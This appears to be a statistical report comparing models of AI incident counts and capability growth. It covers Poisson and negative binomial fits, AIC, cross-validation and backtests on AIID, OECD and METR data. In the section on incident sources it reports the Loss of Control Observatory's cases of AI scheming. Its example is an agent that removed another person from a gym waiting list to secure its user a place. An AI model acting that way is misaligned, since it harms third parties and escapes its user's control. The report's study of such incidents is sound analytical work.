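# Comparing statistical models of AI incident rates and capability jumps

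## What is being counted, measured and modelled?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) rest largely on two kinds of data. The first is a count of incidents, logged in a database, in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The second is a series of test results showing how difficult a task the best AI models could complete at each date. Analysts fit a curve to either series and extend it forward. Usually more than one curve fits, and curves that nearly match over the past can differ widely a few years later, so a forecast depends on the choice of curve as well as on the data.

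### Recorded incidents

The first kind of event is a recorded incident. The incident rate is the number of recorded incidents per month or year. Some writers instead state a rate per unit of use, such as a mile driven.

Public records of AI incidents are mostly second-hand, consisting of what journalists, volunteers and users happen to write down. European Union law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that nobody has a mandate to publish those reports, and that the newer statutes in California and New York don't require public disclosure. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had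 reported fewer than 2% of them.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation. Anyone may submit a report, most often a news article, and human editors decide whether to include it. They define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm, involving an AI system, to people, property or the environment. Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents there in the first half of 2026. On 21 September the front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed an entry numbered 1697, though that is an identifier and not a count. By then the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, had contributed at least 902 incidents, more than half on either figure, so the database's growth rate must depend a good deal on his working hours.

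An entry's date is also not always the date of the event. The items on that September front page included the arrest of a Kansas police officer in 2022 and a knife attack in Zürich in October 2024. Allmendinger and colleagues could establish when the harm began for 1,036 of their 1,901 incidents. For the other 865, they used the date under which a database had listed the incident.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a second, much larger and almost entirely automated collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. About 1,000 of these groups a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger model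 sorts the rest into incidents (where harm occurred), hazards (where harm could plausibly follow) and unrelated news. The software then classifies the individual articles in the same way and uses the majority result. The OECD says this produces around 10 entries a day in one passage of that document and around 30 in another. In 2026, AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

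The third source, the Loss of Control Observatory, is newer and narrower. It collects cases in which an AI system in ordinary use acted outside its user's control. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, manages it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Monitoring began in November 2025. The cases come from users' posts on the social network X, and software developers posted most of them. A case qualifies if there is clear evidence suggesting scheming (roughly, the covert pursuit of aims the user did not intend) or related behaviour. In one case, described in Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), a personal agent removed another member from the waiting list for a gym class so that its own user would get a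 place. The Observatory logged more than 300 cases in July 2026 and, by late August, more than 1,600 for the year.

These totals should not be added together or compared directly, because an "entry" means something different in each collection. AIM's software turned newspaper coverage of the Observatory's three hundred July cases into a single entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Conversely, AIM gathers articles for only four days after an event, so later coverage of the same event is likely to produce a second entry. A single AIID entry can also cover many cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm, and found twelve matching entries for 2025. They estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, because a few of the entries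 summarised whole populations of users.

Cleaning the data changes the totals considerably. In September 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues pooled the AIID, AIM and a third repository called AIAAIC, removed reports in which no harm had occurred and joined duplicates. This left 9,001 distinct incidents since 2016. They credited 6,129 of these to AIM, about two thirds of the number AIM had shown some months before. AIM's number fell partly because the researchers credited some incidents it shared with the other two repositories to those repositories instead. Even a perfectly clean count would still depend on how widely people use AI and how readily they report trouble, as well as on how often AI does harm.

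### Measured capability

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures capability by time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method, which fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to task length and takes the length at which the curve crosses 50% as the time horizon. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons longer than that.

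The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, which the research institute Epoch AI estimates from the model's results on many standard tests. Models can be compared even if they never took the same tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a score of 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's page on that model.

### Models, parameters and likelihood

A statistical model of such a series consists of a rule for the expected value of each observation and a rule for how the observations vary around it. Three yearly incident totals can illustrate both rules. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) quotes them from the Stanford AI Index, an annual statistical survey: 149 in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025.

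The usual starting point for modelling the scatter in counts is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a given average rate. If the expected count is λ, the probability of observing y events is λ^y × e^(−λ) / y!, and the standard deviation, which is the typical deviation from λ, is the square root of λ. If 248 incidents are expected in a year, the actual count would typically differ from that by about 16. Real counts often vary more than this, which statisticians call overdispersion, but the Poisson distribution is adequate for a first example.

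The rule for the expected value contains unknown numbers, called the model's parameters. The simplest model has only one, a rate λ that is the same every year. The likelihood of a given λ is the probability of each of the three observed counts under that λ, multiplied together. Maximum likelihood estimation means choosing the parameter value with the highest likelihood, which here is the average of the three counts, 248. Even at this best-fitting value, the 2023 count is more than six standard deviations below the expected count and the 2025 count is more than seven above it, which rules out a constant rate.

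Two rules with two parameters each do far better. A straight line adds a fixed number of incidents each year, and an exponential multiplies the count by a fixed factor each year. The maximum likelihood estimates are a starting level of 144.6 and an increase of 103.4 incidents a year for the line, and a starting level of 149.2 and a factor of 1.56 a year for the exponential.

| Year | Recorded | Line | Exponential |
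|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 149 | 145 | 149 |
| 2024 | 233 | 248 | 233 |
| 2025 | 362 | 351 | 362 |
| 2026 | | 455 | 564 |
| 2028 | | 661 | 1,370 |
| 2030 | | 868 | 3,325 |

The fitted exponential passes almost exactly through the three points. The fitted line's largest miss is 15 incidents, in 2024, which is less than one standard deviation, and chance alone would produce a miss that large in many years. The three counts are about twice as probable under the exponential as under the line, which is only weak evidence for the exponential.

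A closer fit can even be a sign of overfitting, in which a model fits the random scatter in the data along with the trend and so tends to do worse on new observations. If the rule is given a third parameter, so that the line can bend into a parabola, it passes exactly through all three points. Extended backwards, the same parabola gives 167 incidents for 2020, more than in 2023, and 116 for 2021. Nothing in the data supports that earlier decline, which results from forcing the curve to match all three counts exactly. Overfitting was inevitable here because the model had as many parameters as observations.

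Capability can be modelled in the same way. In a common model, the expected logarithm of the time horizon rises in a straight line with the release date, which amounts to exponential growth in the horizon itself, and the scatter around that line follows a bell curve. Maximum likelihood then reduces to least squares. But each data point itself comes from a fitted curve, so its error depends partly on how METR or Epoch AI fitted that curve.

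### Two kinds of doubt

Even if the exponential is the right model, three counts do not fix its growth factor exactly. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of 1.42 to 1.71 for the factor, which puts the expected count for 2028 between about 965 and 1,945. This is parameter uncertainty, or uncertainty about the numbers inside a given model. It can be wide, but standard software calculates it routinely, and most published error bars show this kind of uncertainty.

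The same calculation for the line gives about 570 to 755 incidents in 2028. The two ranges do not overlap. Somebody who fitted only the line would report a fairly narrow interval, and if growth is exponential, the true expected value would lie far outside it. Each interval is calculated on the assumption that its own model is correct. Doubt about which model is correct is called model uncertainty. A single fit does not show it, and in this example it matters more than the uncertainty that a single fit does show.

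### Jumps, steps and bends

A capability jump is a gain much larger than the earlier trend predicted. What follows the jump matters at least as much as its size. For example, the longest time horizon might have been doubling every six months when a new model reaches four hours instead of the predicted two. If the horizon keeps doubling every six months from there, the series has had a level shift, a one-off step that leaves it at twice the old trend, or six months ahead of it. If the horizon starts doubling every three months instead, the series has had a slope change, a lasting change in its growth rate, and the gap from the old trend keeps widening. The breakpoint is the date at which a fitted trend is allowed to change. On the day the four-hour model appears, a level shift, a slope change and a measurement that was too high all look the same.

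Incident counts raise the same puzzle. *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2026), an unsigned blog post and a weak source, puts the Observatory's July total at 306, up 93.67% on June, which implies 158 for June. If Eastern Eye is right that more than 1,600 cases belong to 2026, the year's other months averaged roughly 190 or more. If so, June was a quiet month, and some of July's "doubling" was a return to the usual level. The blog post gives a similar figure as the total so far, without tying it to 2026. If that total includes earlier years, June may have been an ordinary month.

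### Short series, moving instruments

All of this would be easier with long records kept the same way throughout. The Observatory had nine months of data at the end of July 2026. AIM's record is longer, but in November 2024 the OECD replaced its machine-learning classifier with language models, and it has had to re-annotate the earlier entries to match the later ones. Such a change can produce a level shift in the counts even when nothing in the world has changed. METR has a similar problem with tasks longer than 16 hours, where an apparent flattening of the trend could mean that progress has slowed or that the tasks are too short.

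Forecasters want to know about dates well beyond the data. A projection to 2030 from the Stanford totals extends five years past the end of a series that spans two years, and by 2030 the exponential projection is nearly four times the linear one. New observations will eventually separate the models, but slowly. A prediction interval, the range meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability, must account for both the scatter in the data and the uncertainty in the parameters. For 2026, the 95% prediction interval is roughly 390 to 520 incidents for the linear model and 460 to 680 for the exponential, so a count of 490 would fall inside both.

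## How is one fitted model judged against another?

Until enough new observations arrive, analysts have to rank the candidate models by scoring each one with the data they already have. Some scores measure how close a fitted curve comes to the points used to fit it, and others estimate how well it would predict points that were not used. Models can rank differently on different scores, so a claim that one curve "fits better" means little without the name of the score.

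### Two curves through three counts

One forecasting study used AIID totals of 98 incidents for 2022, 149 for 2023 and 215 for 2024. A straight line from the first count to the last gives 156.5 for 2023, while an exponential curve through the same two counts gives about 145, the square root of 98 × 215. The recorded 149 is 7.5 below the line and about 4 above the exponential. Under the Poisson distribution, a count of that size typically differs from its expected value by about 12, so the 2023 total is consistent with both curves.

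The linear model adds 58.5 incidents a year and reaches about 566 in 2030, while the exponential model grows by 48% a year and reaches about 2,270. The two differ by 11 incidents in 2023, but by 2030 the exponential projection is about four times as high.

### Closeness of fit

The oldest score is the sum of squared errors, which is 56 for the line and 15 for the exponential. R² puts the same information on a fixed scale. It equals one minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations of the counts from their average, so a perfect fit has an R² of 1. The line has an R² of 0.992 and the exponential 0.998. Almost any steadily rising curve gets a high R² on steadily rising data, so neither value is as impressive as it looks.

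A second weakness is that squared error on the fitted points cannot rise when a curve gains a parameter. The blog post *I didn’t see any METR graph extrapolations* plots METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, finds that a quadratic fits much better than a straight line, and then tries two joined lines, with software choosing the breakpoint. A straight line is a special case of both alternatives, so both were bound to fit at least as well, whatever the true trend. The size of the improvement may still be informative, but judging it requires either a penalty for the extra parameters or data that the fit did not use.

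### Charging for parameters

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters and ln L is the natural logarithm of the highest likelihood the model can reach. A lower AIC is better. *Multimodel Inference* (Burnham and Anderson, 2004) explains the penalty for parameters. The aim is to minimize the information lost when a model is used to approximate reality. That loss can't be calculated directly without knowing reality, but Hirotugu Akaike found that a model's log-likelihood on the data used to fit it overstates its expected log-likelihood on new data by roughly k. AIC therefore subtracts k from the log-likelihood and, for historical reasons, multiplies the result by −2. The comparison is meaningful even if none of the candidate models is true.

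The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is k ln n − 2 ln L, where n is the number of observations. Comparing models by BIC approximates comparing how probable the data are under each model, averaged over the parameter values the model allows. With eight or more observations, BIC penalizes each parameter more than AIC does, and the penalty grows with n.

When the line and the exponential are fitted to the AIID totals by maximum likelihood, they no longer pass exactly through the end points. The 2030 forecast becomes 557 for the line and 2,237 for the exponential. The table also includes a constant rate and a parabola through all three counts.

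| Model | k | ln L | AIC | BIC | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1 | −32.8 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 154 |
| Line | 2 | −10.4 | 24.7 | 22.9 | 557 |
| Exponential | 2 | −10.3 | 24.5 | 22.7 | 2,237 |
| Parabola | 3 | −10.2 | 26.5 | 23.8 | 926 |

Only differences between AIC values are meaningful. As a rule of thumb, Burnham and Anderson give a model within 2 points of the best "substantial support", one that is 4 to 7 points behind considerably less, and one more than 10 points behind essentially none. The exponential scores best here. The line is 0.2 points behind it and the parabola 1.9, so all three have substantial support, while the constant rate is 43 points behind and has essentially none. The exponential's lead over the line is weak evidence that it is the better model, because if the line had generated these counts, an exponential would still have scored better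 a little over a third of the time.

Even these AIC values penalize extra parameters too lightly, because the penalty of 2k is accurate only for large samples. A corrected version for small samples, AICc, adds 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1). Burnham and Anderson recommend it unless there are more than about 40 observations per parameter, which for a two-parameter curve means about 80 years of annual totals. With three counts and two parameters, the denominator is zero and the correction is infinite. For the parabola, the correction is negative, which makes no sense. Three counts can rule out a constant rate, but they are too few for AICc to rank sloped or curved models.

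A breakpoint found by a software search is a fitted parameter, so it counts towards k, the number of parameters, as does the size of the scatter in a least-squares fit. BIC also needs n, the number of observations, which can be counted in more than one way for capability data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. If each AI model is one observation of the trend, the BIC penalty is 3.3 points per parameter. If each pairing of an AI model with a task is an observation, n is up to 5,928 and the penalty rises to as much as 8.7. The smaller penalty seems better for a question about the trend over time, because thousands of task results from the same 26 AI models still give only 26 points on the time axis.

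### Raw values, logarithms and loss functions

Squared error also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose a curve predicts two minutes for an early AI model whose time horizon was four minutes, and eight hours for a recent one whose horizon was sixteen hours. Both predictions are too low by a factor of two, so the two errors count equally on a logarithmic scale. In minutes, the errors are 2 and 480, and after squaring, the second counts 57,600 times as much as the first. A curve fitted to the raw horizons therefore depends almost entirely on the last few AI models.

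Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight curves to four measures of capability, and it takes logarithms of METR's time horizons before fitting. The curve labeled "exponential" is therefore exponential in the logarithm, which makes it a double exponential in hours.

An AIC value for logged data cannot validly be compared with one for raw data. *Appropriate Model Selection*, a university handout by McLaughlin, lists this comparison as a common mistake, along with comparing AIC values from different data sets. The AIID totals show how large the error can be. When the line is fitted to the counts and the exponential to their logarithms, both by least squares, AIC is n ln(σ²) + 2k, where σ² is the average squared residual. This gives 13.6 for the line and −20.4 for the exponential. By Burnham and Anderson's thresholds, a gap of 34 would leave the line with no support.

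Most of that gap comes from the units. The exponential is fitted to logarithms of counts, which are small numbers, so its squared misses are small too. Adding twice the sum of the logged counts (29.9 here) to the exponential's score puts the two fits on the same scale and reduces the gap to 4, still far larger than the 0.2 in the table. The rest of the discrepancy comes from how the noise is estimated. Least squares estimates the scatter from the misses themselves. For three points close to a line, that gives a typical scatter of 3.5 incidents, whereas the Poisson distribution implies about 12. If the noise were really as small as 3.5 incidents, a miss of a few incidents would count heavily against the line.

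Models can also differ in their loss function, the quantity that fitting minimises. METR fitted its original success curves by minimising a weighted loss, so that large families of similar tasks would not dominate. One of Nguyen and Fithian's alternatives maximises the likelihood of a fuller model, in which tasks from the same family share part of their difficulty. Because neither model can be judged fairly by the loss the other minimises, Nguyen and Fithian divided the data into five parts, predicted each part from the other four, and judged every model's predictions by the same measures. They used proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster can do no better on average than to state the probabilities they believe. One example is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure.

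### Leaving observations out

Cross-validation means scoring a model on data left out of the fit. In the leave-one-out version, the analyst removes one observation, fits the model to the rest, records the probability it gives to the missing observation, and repeats this for every observation. Each probability is an average over the parameter values that the remaining data leave plausible. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) defines the resulting score, ELPD-LOO, as the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so higher is better (ELPD stands for expected log predictive density). Squared error measures only the accuracy of the central forecast, but ELPD-LOO also depends on the stated uncertainty. A confident forecast raises the score when the observation falls where the model predicted and lowers it sharply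 when it does not.

Fitting a model once per observation can take a long time. For a data set of radon levels in 919 Minnesota houses, the full procedure took Vehtari and colleagues more than 20 hours. Their approximation fits the model once, which took 93 seconds, and then reweights the result as if each house in turn were missing, which took less than five seconds more. A diagnostic identifies any observation so influential that the model must be refitted without it.

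The AIID totals require only three refits, which can be done on a pocket calculator. Each refit removes one count, and both curves then pass exactly through the remaining two. The last column gives the exponential's advantage in log probability. For simplicity, the calculation uses each curve's single best fit instead of averaging over plausible parameter values.

| Year left out | Recorded | Line | Exponential | Exponential's advantage |
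|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 83 | 103 | 1.14 |
| 2023 | 149 | 156.5 | 145 | 0.13 |
| 2024 | 215 | 200 | 227 | 0.25 |

The exponential model does better in all three years, by a total of 1.53. But three quarters of that difference comes from 2022, and a somewhat different count that year would have changed the total substantially.

### When is a difference large enough?

A standard error measures that fragility. Because both models are evaluated on the same data, Vehtari and colleagues take the difference between them for each observation, then multiply the standard deviation of those differences by √n. For the three advantages in the table, this gives 0.96. The exponential's lead is about 1.6 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

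In the radon data, which cover 919 houses, adding the uranium content of the soil improved the score by 10.2 with a standard error of 5.1. A difference of two standard errors is suggestive but not strong evidence. In another of their examples, a survey of households in Bangladesh with arsenic in their wells, Vehtari and colleagues compared a model using the arsenic level with one using its logarithm. The logarithmic model scored better by 16.4, with a standard error of 4.4. Plotting the difference for each household showed that most of the gap came from 10 to 15 households with high arsenic levels that had not switched wells. A similar plot for an incident series would show whether the result depends on one unusual year.

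The standard error is an estimate, and often a poor one. Each observation helps to fit the model in every round except the one that leaves it out, so the terms in the sum are not independent. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues, 2020) uses data simulated from known processes to compare the estimated uncertainty with the true error. The estimate was unreliable, and the usual standard error often too small, when the two models made similar predictions, when the data contained outliers that fitted neither model, or when there were few observations. Short series of incidents or AI models have few observations, and rival growth curves make similar predictions for past data, so the 0.96 above deserves little trust.

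More data do not always solve this problem. Sivula and colleagues studied a simple case where the larger model contains the smaller one plus a term with no real effect, much as a quadratic trend contains a straight one. If both models describe the noise correctly, the smaller model's expected lead levels off at about 0.7 standard deviations, however long the series becomes. This implies that the larger model still wins about one comparison in six. Choosing it does little harm to predictions within the range of the data, where the extra term's contribution is close to zero, but can cause larger errors when a forecaster extends a quadratic years beyond the last observation.

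Two models "fit equally well" when the difference between their scores is too small, compared with its standard error, to rank them. They may still differ greatly in what they predict and in how plausible they were beforehand.

The blog post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the data don't clearly favor any of four shapes of capability growth, although their forecasts diverge by years. Their ELPD-LOO scores lie within about 6 points of one another, and all four have a Brier score of 0.067. Without a standard error, 6 points would not obviously be a tie. AIC doubles the log-likelihood, so the gap corresponds to about 12 points of AIC, enough to dismiss the weakest shape under Burnham and Anderson's rule of thumb. That rule ignores how much the gap would vary from one set of data to another, so the standard error is the better guide here, despite its faults.

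Vehtari and colleagues point out that the score also depends on how the analyst chooses to divide the data into observations. The growth models in the blog post let each AI model lie somewhat above or below the trend. If an analyst leaves out a single task result, the same AI model's ability can still be estimated from its other results, so the trend hardly affects the prediction. Very different trends could then get almost the same score. Leaving out all of one AI model's results would be a harder test of the trend.

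Model comparisons give clearer results when there is more data. Korenblit, following up that post, compared three distributions for the time humans take on METR's tasks. They scored −1097.5, −1164.9 and −1219.3, so the best led the second by 67 points. METR typically has about four human attempts per task, which gives hundreds of timings, compared with a few dozen AI models for the growth curves. The 67-point lead also needs a standard error, but it is more than ten times the gap between the growth curves.

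### Predicting later data from earlier data

Leave-one-out cross-validation ignores the order of events. In the AIID example, two of the three tests used the 2024 count to help predict an earlier year, which no forecaster can do. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) states that cross-validation needs data divided into separate pieces that are, ideally, independent given the model. In a time series, the same cause often pushes neighbouring points off the trend, such as a burst of press interest or a family of closely related AI models. Predicting a missing point between two known ones is therefore easier than predicting a point past the end of the series.

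A backtest fits a model on earlier data and scores it on later data. For the AIID totals, only one such test is possible, which is predicting 2024 from 2022 and 2023. The linear model predicted 200, which was 15 below the actual 215, and the exponential model predicted 227, which was 12 above it. Each error was about one Poisson standard deviation or less.

In an expanding-window backtest, the analyst repeats this from successive starting points. Epoch AI first fitted all eight curves to a stretch of data just long enough to give each curve at least four or five points, then measured their errors on the data that followed. The analysts then added one observation to the window and fitted and scored the curves again. They recorded the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared miss) for the next point alone and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. They chose six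 months as the main measure in advance, so that they could not look at the results and pick whichever of the five horizons favoured a particular curve.

Averaging a fitted model's errors over AI model releases gives more weight to months with many releases, so Epoch AI also calculated errors on values interpolated for each day. It prepared the data in four ways, for example keeping only AI models that set a new record, or only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its high-level conclusions were much the same each time.

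A backtest has fewer independent tests than it appears to, because the same later AI models appear in several six-month test periods as the training window grows. One surprising release therefore affects several errors in a row. For METR's horizons, the first training window ended in January 2024 and Epoch AI published in April 2026, which leaves room for only about four six-month periods that do not overlap. As an approximate check in place of a standard error, Epoch AI dropped one observation at a time, or a tenth of the days at a time for daily data, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI described this as a way to see which curves come close to the best, not as a formal test.

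Accurate forecasts six months ahead are also limited evidence that a model will be accurate for 2030, because curves that separate slowly look alike in any short backtest. Hindsight can still influence which models are tested, even though a backtest keeps later data out of their parameters. For example, one of Epoch AI's eight curves has separate trends for reasoning models (AI models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) and for all others. A forecaster at the start of 2024 would have had little reason to separate the two groups.

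### The cost of picking a winner

If eight curves are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the top score will still be above average. If the chance errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the top-scoring curve will look about 1.4 standard deviations better than it is. Rival curves fitted to the same data have related errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. For this reason, Vehtari and colleagues advise against using cross-validation to pick one model from a large number. Burnham and Anderson recommend a short list of candidates based on knowledge of the subject. They had seen analysts fit more than a million models to samples of 60 to 200 observations, and considered this unreasonable.

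The winning model's prediction interval assumes that the model's form is correct, so it leaves out uncertainty about that form. Chatfield (1995), in *Model Uncertainty, Data Mining and Statistical Inference*, argued that this uncertainty is likely to be more serious than the kinds statisticians had studied far more. He warned that when analysts choose and fit a model on the same data, prediction intervals come out too narrow and parameter estimates can be biased.

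An analyst who chose the exponential model for its 0.2-point advantage in AIC would report a 95% prediction interval of roughly 1,020 to 4,920 incidents for 2030. An analyst who chose the linear model would report about 430 to 690. Neither interval includes the other model's central forecast, and neither reflects how close the two AIC scores were.

Near-ties of this kind are common. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many different models with about the same accuracy the Rashomon effect. Epoch AI responded by keeping a set of best-performing curves. An analyst can also weight all the candidates by their scores. Chatfield also discussed resampling, in which the analyst draws many artificial data sets from the original and checks how much the forecasts vary. To capture uncertainty about the choice of model, the analyst has to repeat the whole search for the best curve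 on each artificial data set, because refitting only the original winner would produce much the same narrow interval.

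## Which models describe how often AI incidents are recorded?

The linear and exponential models used so far differ in how the expected count changes over time. Both assume that actual counts vary around the expected count according to a Poisson distribution. Other models allow more variation than a Poisson distribution does, or let one incident raise the chance of the next.

Four quarterly counts from the AI Incident Database (AIID) are enough to compare these models. Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, publishes a roundup of new entries every three months. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) listed 101 for August to October 2025. His roundups of February, May and August 2026 listed 108, 109 and 148 for the next three quarters. Each roundup counts entries by when the AIID added them, not by when the incidents happened.

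| Quarter | New entries | Expected, constant rate | Expected, growing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug–Oct 2025 | 101 | 116.5 | 96 |
| Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 108 | 116.5 | 109 |
| Feb–Apr 2026 | 109 | 116.5 | 123 |
| May–Jul 2026 | 148 | 116.5 | 139 |

### A constant rate

The simplest candidate is a Poisson model with a constant rate λ, so that the expected count over a period of length T is μ = λT. The best estimate of the quarterly rate is the average of the four counts, 116.5. A quick test of the model is to divide the sum of the squared deviations from the average by the average, which gives 11.7. If a constant rate had produced the counts, the result would typically be about 3, one less than the number of counts, and would exceed 11.3 only one time in 100.

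The apparently clear rejection of a constant rate depends on one editor's decision. Fifteen of the 148 entries in the last quarter concern Kosovo. Atherton explains that reports of manipulated media around the country's election led him to search the local press and then work backwards in time. Without those 15 entries, the statistic falls to 5.2, and a constant rate would produce a value that high about one time in six. Subtracting them shows how sensitive the result is to a small change in the data, but it is not a fair correction, because Atherton had run similar searches of Balkan sources in the previous quarter.

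Later entries are evidence against a constant rate. In mid-November 2026, the front page of the AI Incident Database showed an entry numbered 1828, 210 above the last one in the August roundup. A constant rate would have produced about 135 entries in those three and a half months. The numbering may have gaps, and the August roundup missed a few events from late July, but neither is likely to explain a difference of 75.

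### Types of incident not yet seen

The constant-rate model is still useful for types of incident that have never occurred. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). Setting this equal to 5% gives np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. For a Poisson rate, the bound after T years without an event is about 3/T per year.

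This bound is often less reassuring than a record with no events. After five years without an event, the rate could be as high as 0.6 a year, which would mean a 45% chance of at least one event in the sixth year. The same reasoning applies to shares of incidents. If none of roughly 1,600 AIID entries is of a certain type, that type could still make up 0.19% of incidents, and a year with 1,900 entries could include three or four.

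The bound assumes that past and future trials are alike and that somebody would have recorded the event if it had happened. A type of incident that only a new kind of AI system can cause violates the first assumption, because the years before that system existed were not really trials. The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, since a record with no events is just as consistent with a rate of zero.

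### Growth, and a change in growth

Poisson regression lets the expected count change over time. The model is usually written ln μ = a + bt, where μ is the expected count, t is the date, a sets the starting level and e^b is the factor by which the expected count grows each period. The exponential curves fitted earlier in this report all have this form. The best fit to the four quarters is growth of 13% a quarter, or 63% a year. The test statistic drops to 2.4, where about 2 is typical, so there is no need to add extra scatter to the model. The fit also predicts about 186 new entries for the period up to mid-November, less than two Poisson standard deviations below the 210 suggested by the numbering.

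A hinge allows the growth rate to change at a set date τ:

ln μ = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

Before τ, the last term is zero and the count grows by a factor of e^b each period. After τ, it grows by a factor of e^(b + c). The growth rate changes at τ but the level does not jump, so on a logarithmic plot the counts would follow two straight lines that meet at τ. The hinge's extra parameter is justified if a single line leaves long runs of consecutive points all above or all below it.

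There is some reason to expect a hinge in the AIID's yearly counts around 2022. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, notes that the count stayed under 100 until 2022. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies AIID entries by type of risk, incidents involving systems that generate video, voices or images have risen dramatically since 2022 and now make up around half of the total. Cheap image and voice generators are a plausible cause of faster growth.

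But the AIID only launched in 2020, so its editors had to find earlier incidents in retrospect, while they could log later ones as the news came out. The start of regular logging would also produce a bend around 2021, and the yearly totals aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

### More scatter than Poisson allows

In a Poisson model, the variance of the count equals its mean. The negative binomial model allows a larger variance by drawing each period's rate from a gamma distribution, a distribution over positive numbers, with mean μ and variance αμ². The count varies around the rate, and the rate itself varies, so the count's variance is μ + αμ². When α is zero, the model reduces to the Poisson.

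The variance of the four quarterly counts is 454, about 3.9 times their mean. If the average rate is constant, that implies an α of about 0.025 and a standard deviation of 21 entries a quarter, compared with 11 for the Poisson. The gap widens as counts grow. At an expected count of 1,900, the same α gives a standard deviation of about 300, compared with 44 for the Poisson. Wrongly using the Poisson may therefore have little effect on next quarter's forecast interval but make the interval for 2030 far too narrow.

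In a short series, a few high counts in a row can look like growth, so overdispersion and growth can be hard to tell apart. The growing Poisson model treats the 148 as part of a trend, while the negative binomial model treats it as an unusually busy quarter. Work on cyber incidents suggests that the second explanation is worth considering. *Generalized Poisson Difference Autoregressive Processes* (Carallo, Casarin and Robert, 2020) reports that Edwards and colleagues fitted Poisson and negative binomial models to data breaches in 2015 and found overdispersion but no trend over time.

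Scatter around the fitted trend is evidence for a negative binomial model. The three Stanford yearly totals cannot provide this evidence, because fitting two parameters to them leaves too little data to measure the scatter.

### Incidents that set off further incidents

Neither model so far allows one incident to cause another. The Hawkes process does. It describes the rate at each moment, λ(t), as a baseline λ₀ plus a contribution from every earlier event:

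λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ m × e^(−δ(t − Tᵢ))

The sum covers all events before t, and Tᵢ is the time of event i. Each event raises the rate by m, and the increase then fades at a speed set by δ. The total increase over time is m/δ. This is the branching ratio, the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. If the ratio is 0.5, a spontaneous event directly triggers 0.5 events on average, those trigger 0.25, and so on, so the average cluster contains two events, including the first. If the ratio reaches 1, each event triggers at least one more on average, and the rate no longer settles around a stable average.

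The Hawkes process suits cyber attacks because one compromised system can infect another. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet, 2023) cites earlier work in which a Hawkes process captured the clustering of public data breaches, including the correlation between the gaps separating them. The main evidence for the model is this kind of clustering, in which further events should come unusually fast after an event and the excess should then fade.

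Quarterly totals cannot show whether one incident triggers others. Over long periods, the variance of the event count in a Hawkes process with branching ratio r is 1/(1 − r)² times the mean, so a variance-to-mean ratio of 3.9 would fit an r of about one half. A negative binomial model fits the same ratio without any triggering. Distinguishing the two models requires the timing of events within a quarter.

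Even with good timing data, the estimate can be badly wrong if events share an outside cause. Boumezoued and colleagues simulated three days of cyberattacks with a branching ratio of 0.71, meaning that each attack directly triggered 0.71 others on average. Simulated publications of software vulnerabilities triggered additional attacks. The estimated branching ratio was 0.69 when the fitted model included these publications and 1.04 when it left them out, because the simpler model counted their effect as triggering by earlier attacks. A ratio above 1 wrongly implied runaway growth. They then fitted real attacks from a public database called Hackmageddon and found that a better choice of vulnerability list nearly halved the estimated triggering.

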